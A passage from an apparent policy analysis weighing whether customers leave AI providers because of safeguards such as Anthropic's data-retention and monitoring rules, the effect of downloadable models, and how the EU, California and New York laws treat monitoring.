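A company that loses customers after introducing a control may blame the control when the customers left because of price. In August 2026 the Financial Times ran a story headlined "Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive". Willison (2026), under the same title, highlighted some of the story's figures, including a rise in Anthropic's annualised revenue from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

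So customers did not leave Anthropic in large numbers in the first weeks of the storage rule. But the total is weak evidence of the rule's effect, because a customer who objected could use an Opus model with zero retention and still count as a customer. This was the easiest way to avoid the rule. To measure it, Anthropic would have to look at how many zero-retention customers tried the new model.

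There is less evidence that customers leave because of safeguards, but it is more specific. The ARC Prize Foundation objected to exposing its questions, a concern unrelated to price. The payments company Stripe said the new system would enable it to use the covered models, and a professional-services firm said it could now use AI in sensitive areas where it couldn't before. Anthropic chose these testimonials for its own announcement, so they cannot show how common the problem was. The founder of the routing company told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, but he gave the interventions as only part of the reason.

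If more customers used Fable after the September changes, the new storage system would be only one possible cause. On the day Anthropic announced it, the company also released a better model, reduced safeguard interventions and cut the cost of typical workloads by an estimated 25%, or up to about 45% for work done largely by agents.

The company could still get a rough answer from its own records, because the storage rule affected only zero-retention customers while the other changes affected everyone. Take these invented shares of customers using Fable:

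| | Before 1 September | After 1 September | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-retention customers | 10% | 35% | +25 points |
| Other business customers | 30% | 40% | +10 points |

The second group's rise of 10 points is an estimate of the combined effect of the lower price, the better model and the fewer interventions. Relaxing the storage rule would then account for the remaining 15 points of the first group's rise, assuming both groups respond equally to everything else. If banks care less about price than other customers do, relaxing the rule accounts for more than 15 points.

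What the company should do depends on why the customer left. If she left over price, the company can win her back with a discount, without changing the control. If she left because the control conflicted with a legal duty, only changing the control will help. If she left because a classifier kept interrupting her, the company needs to find out whether the interruptions were mistakes before it decides whether to reduce them.

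### Models that customers can download

A customer can also run a model on its own computers. The model's developer then cannot see the requests, store them or suspend the account, and a user with enough skill can remove any restriction built into the model. An arrangement like Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can cover such a copy only if the copy's owner agrees to install it.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting downloadable Chinese models. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, according to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs said companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work. They called the trend a security risk and wanted to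 bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

None of those reasons is a complaint about safeguards, though ease of customising could include a wish to avoid someone else's restrictions. The chairs were making a case about China and did not set out to measure why customers choose one supplier over another. Their report is therefore good evidence that ordinary companies can leave in this way, but weak evidence that American safety controls are causing them to do so.

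Customers' ability to leave still limits what a company can impose on them. A firm that already runs a Chinese model for simple tasks has done much of the work of switching, so a smaller burden would be enough to make it move its remaining tasks. The chairs warned that removing these models later would take years, which suggests that customers who leave this way may not return soon.

Attackers can leave too. If a stricter rule leads a criminal to switch from a monitored model to a downloaded one, the provider will record less misuse, but total misuse may not have fallen. Designers should therefore re-estimate a control's benefit whenever a better downloadable model appears.

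### Whether the law can hold competitors to the same control

If every supplier had to monitor traffic in the same way, customers could not escape the burden by switching suppliers. The US air-cargo screening requirement, for example, applied to every airline carrying passengers from American airports, so none could attract shippers by leaving cargo unscreened. Anthropic's remark about competitors describes the problem that arises when there is no such law. A company might willingly accept the cost of a control if its rivals did, but be unable to afford it alone.

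The main AI laws do not go this far.

| Law | What large developers must do | Does it require monitoring of customers' traffic? | Limit on the burden on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model | Not by any fixed method or period | None specific to safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | No | None |
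| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No | None |

The EU has the strongest basis for a common rule. The AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models are broad enough to include monitoring. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act agree to watch for risks after release. Privacy-preserving logging is one of several possible methods the code lists, so a company could comply without storing every prompt for 30 days.

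California's law gives some protection to controls that a company has already promised. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, and if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A monitoring rule in the framework is therefore harder to drop quietly than one that appears only on a help page. But the law also gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less.

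If developers must report incidents but don't have to look for them, a developer that stores nothing may look safer than a rival that monitors carefully, because it will discover fewer attacks and have fewer to report. Regulators could correct for this by asking each company what share of its traffic it can check across requests, and for how long.

None of the three laws caps the rate of wrongful blocks, sets a deadline for correcting them or grants a right to appeal a classifier's decision. European data-protection law limits the storage of personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, which helps people whose details appear in prompts but not a programmer whose request a classifier wrongly blocks.

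A rule that applies to every developer could also make a bad control last. If legislators had copied Anthropic's June policy and required every developer to hold customers' data for 30 days, some banks and law firms could not have lawfully used the best models, and no supplier could have offered them a better design. It would be safer to require a result, such as the ability to detect misuse across a minimum number of days, and let customers hold the records. To make the review more independent, the law could require an outside auditor, bound by the customer's confidentiality rules, to re-examine a random sample of the cases that customers had closed themselves.
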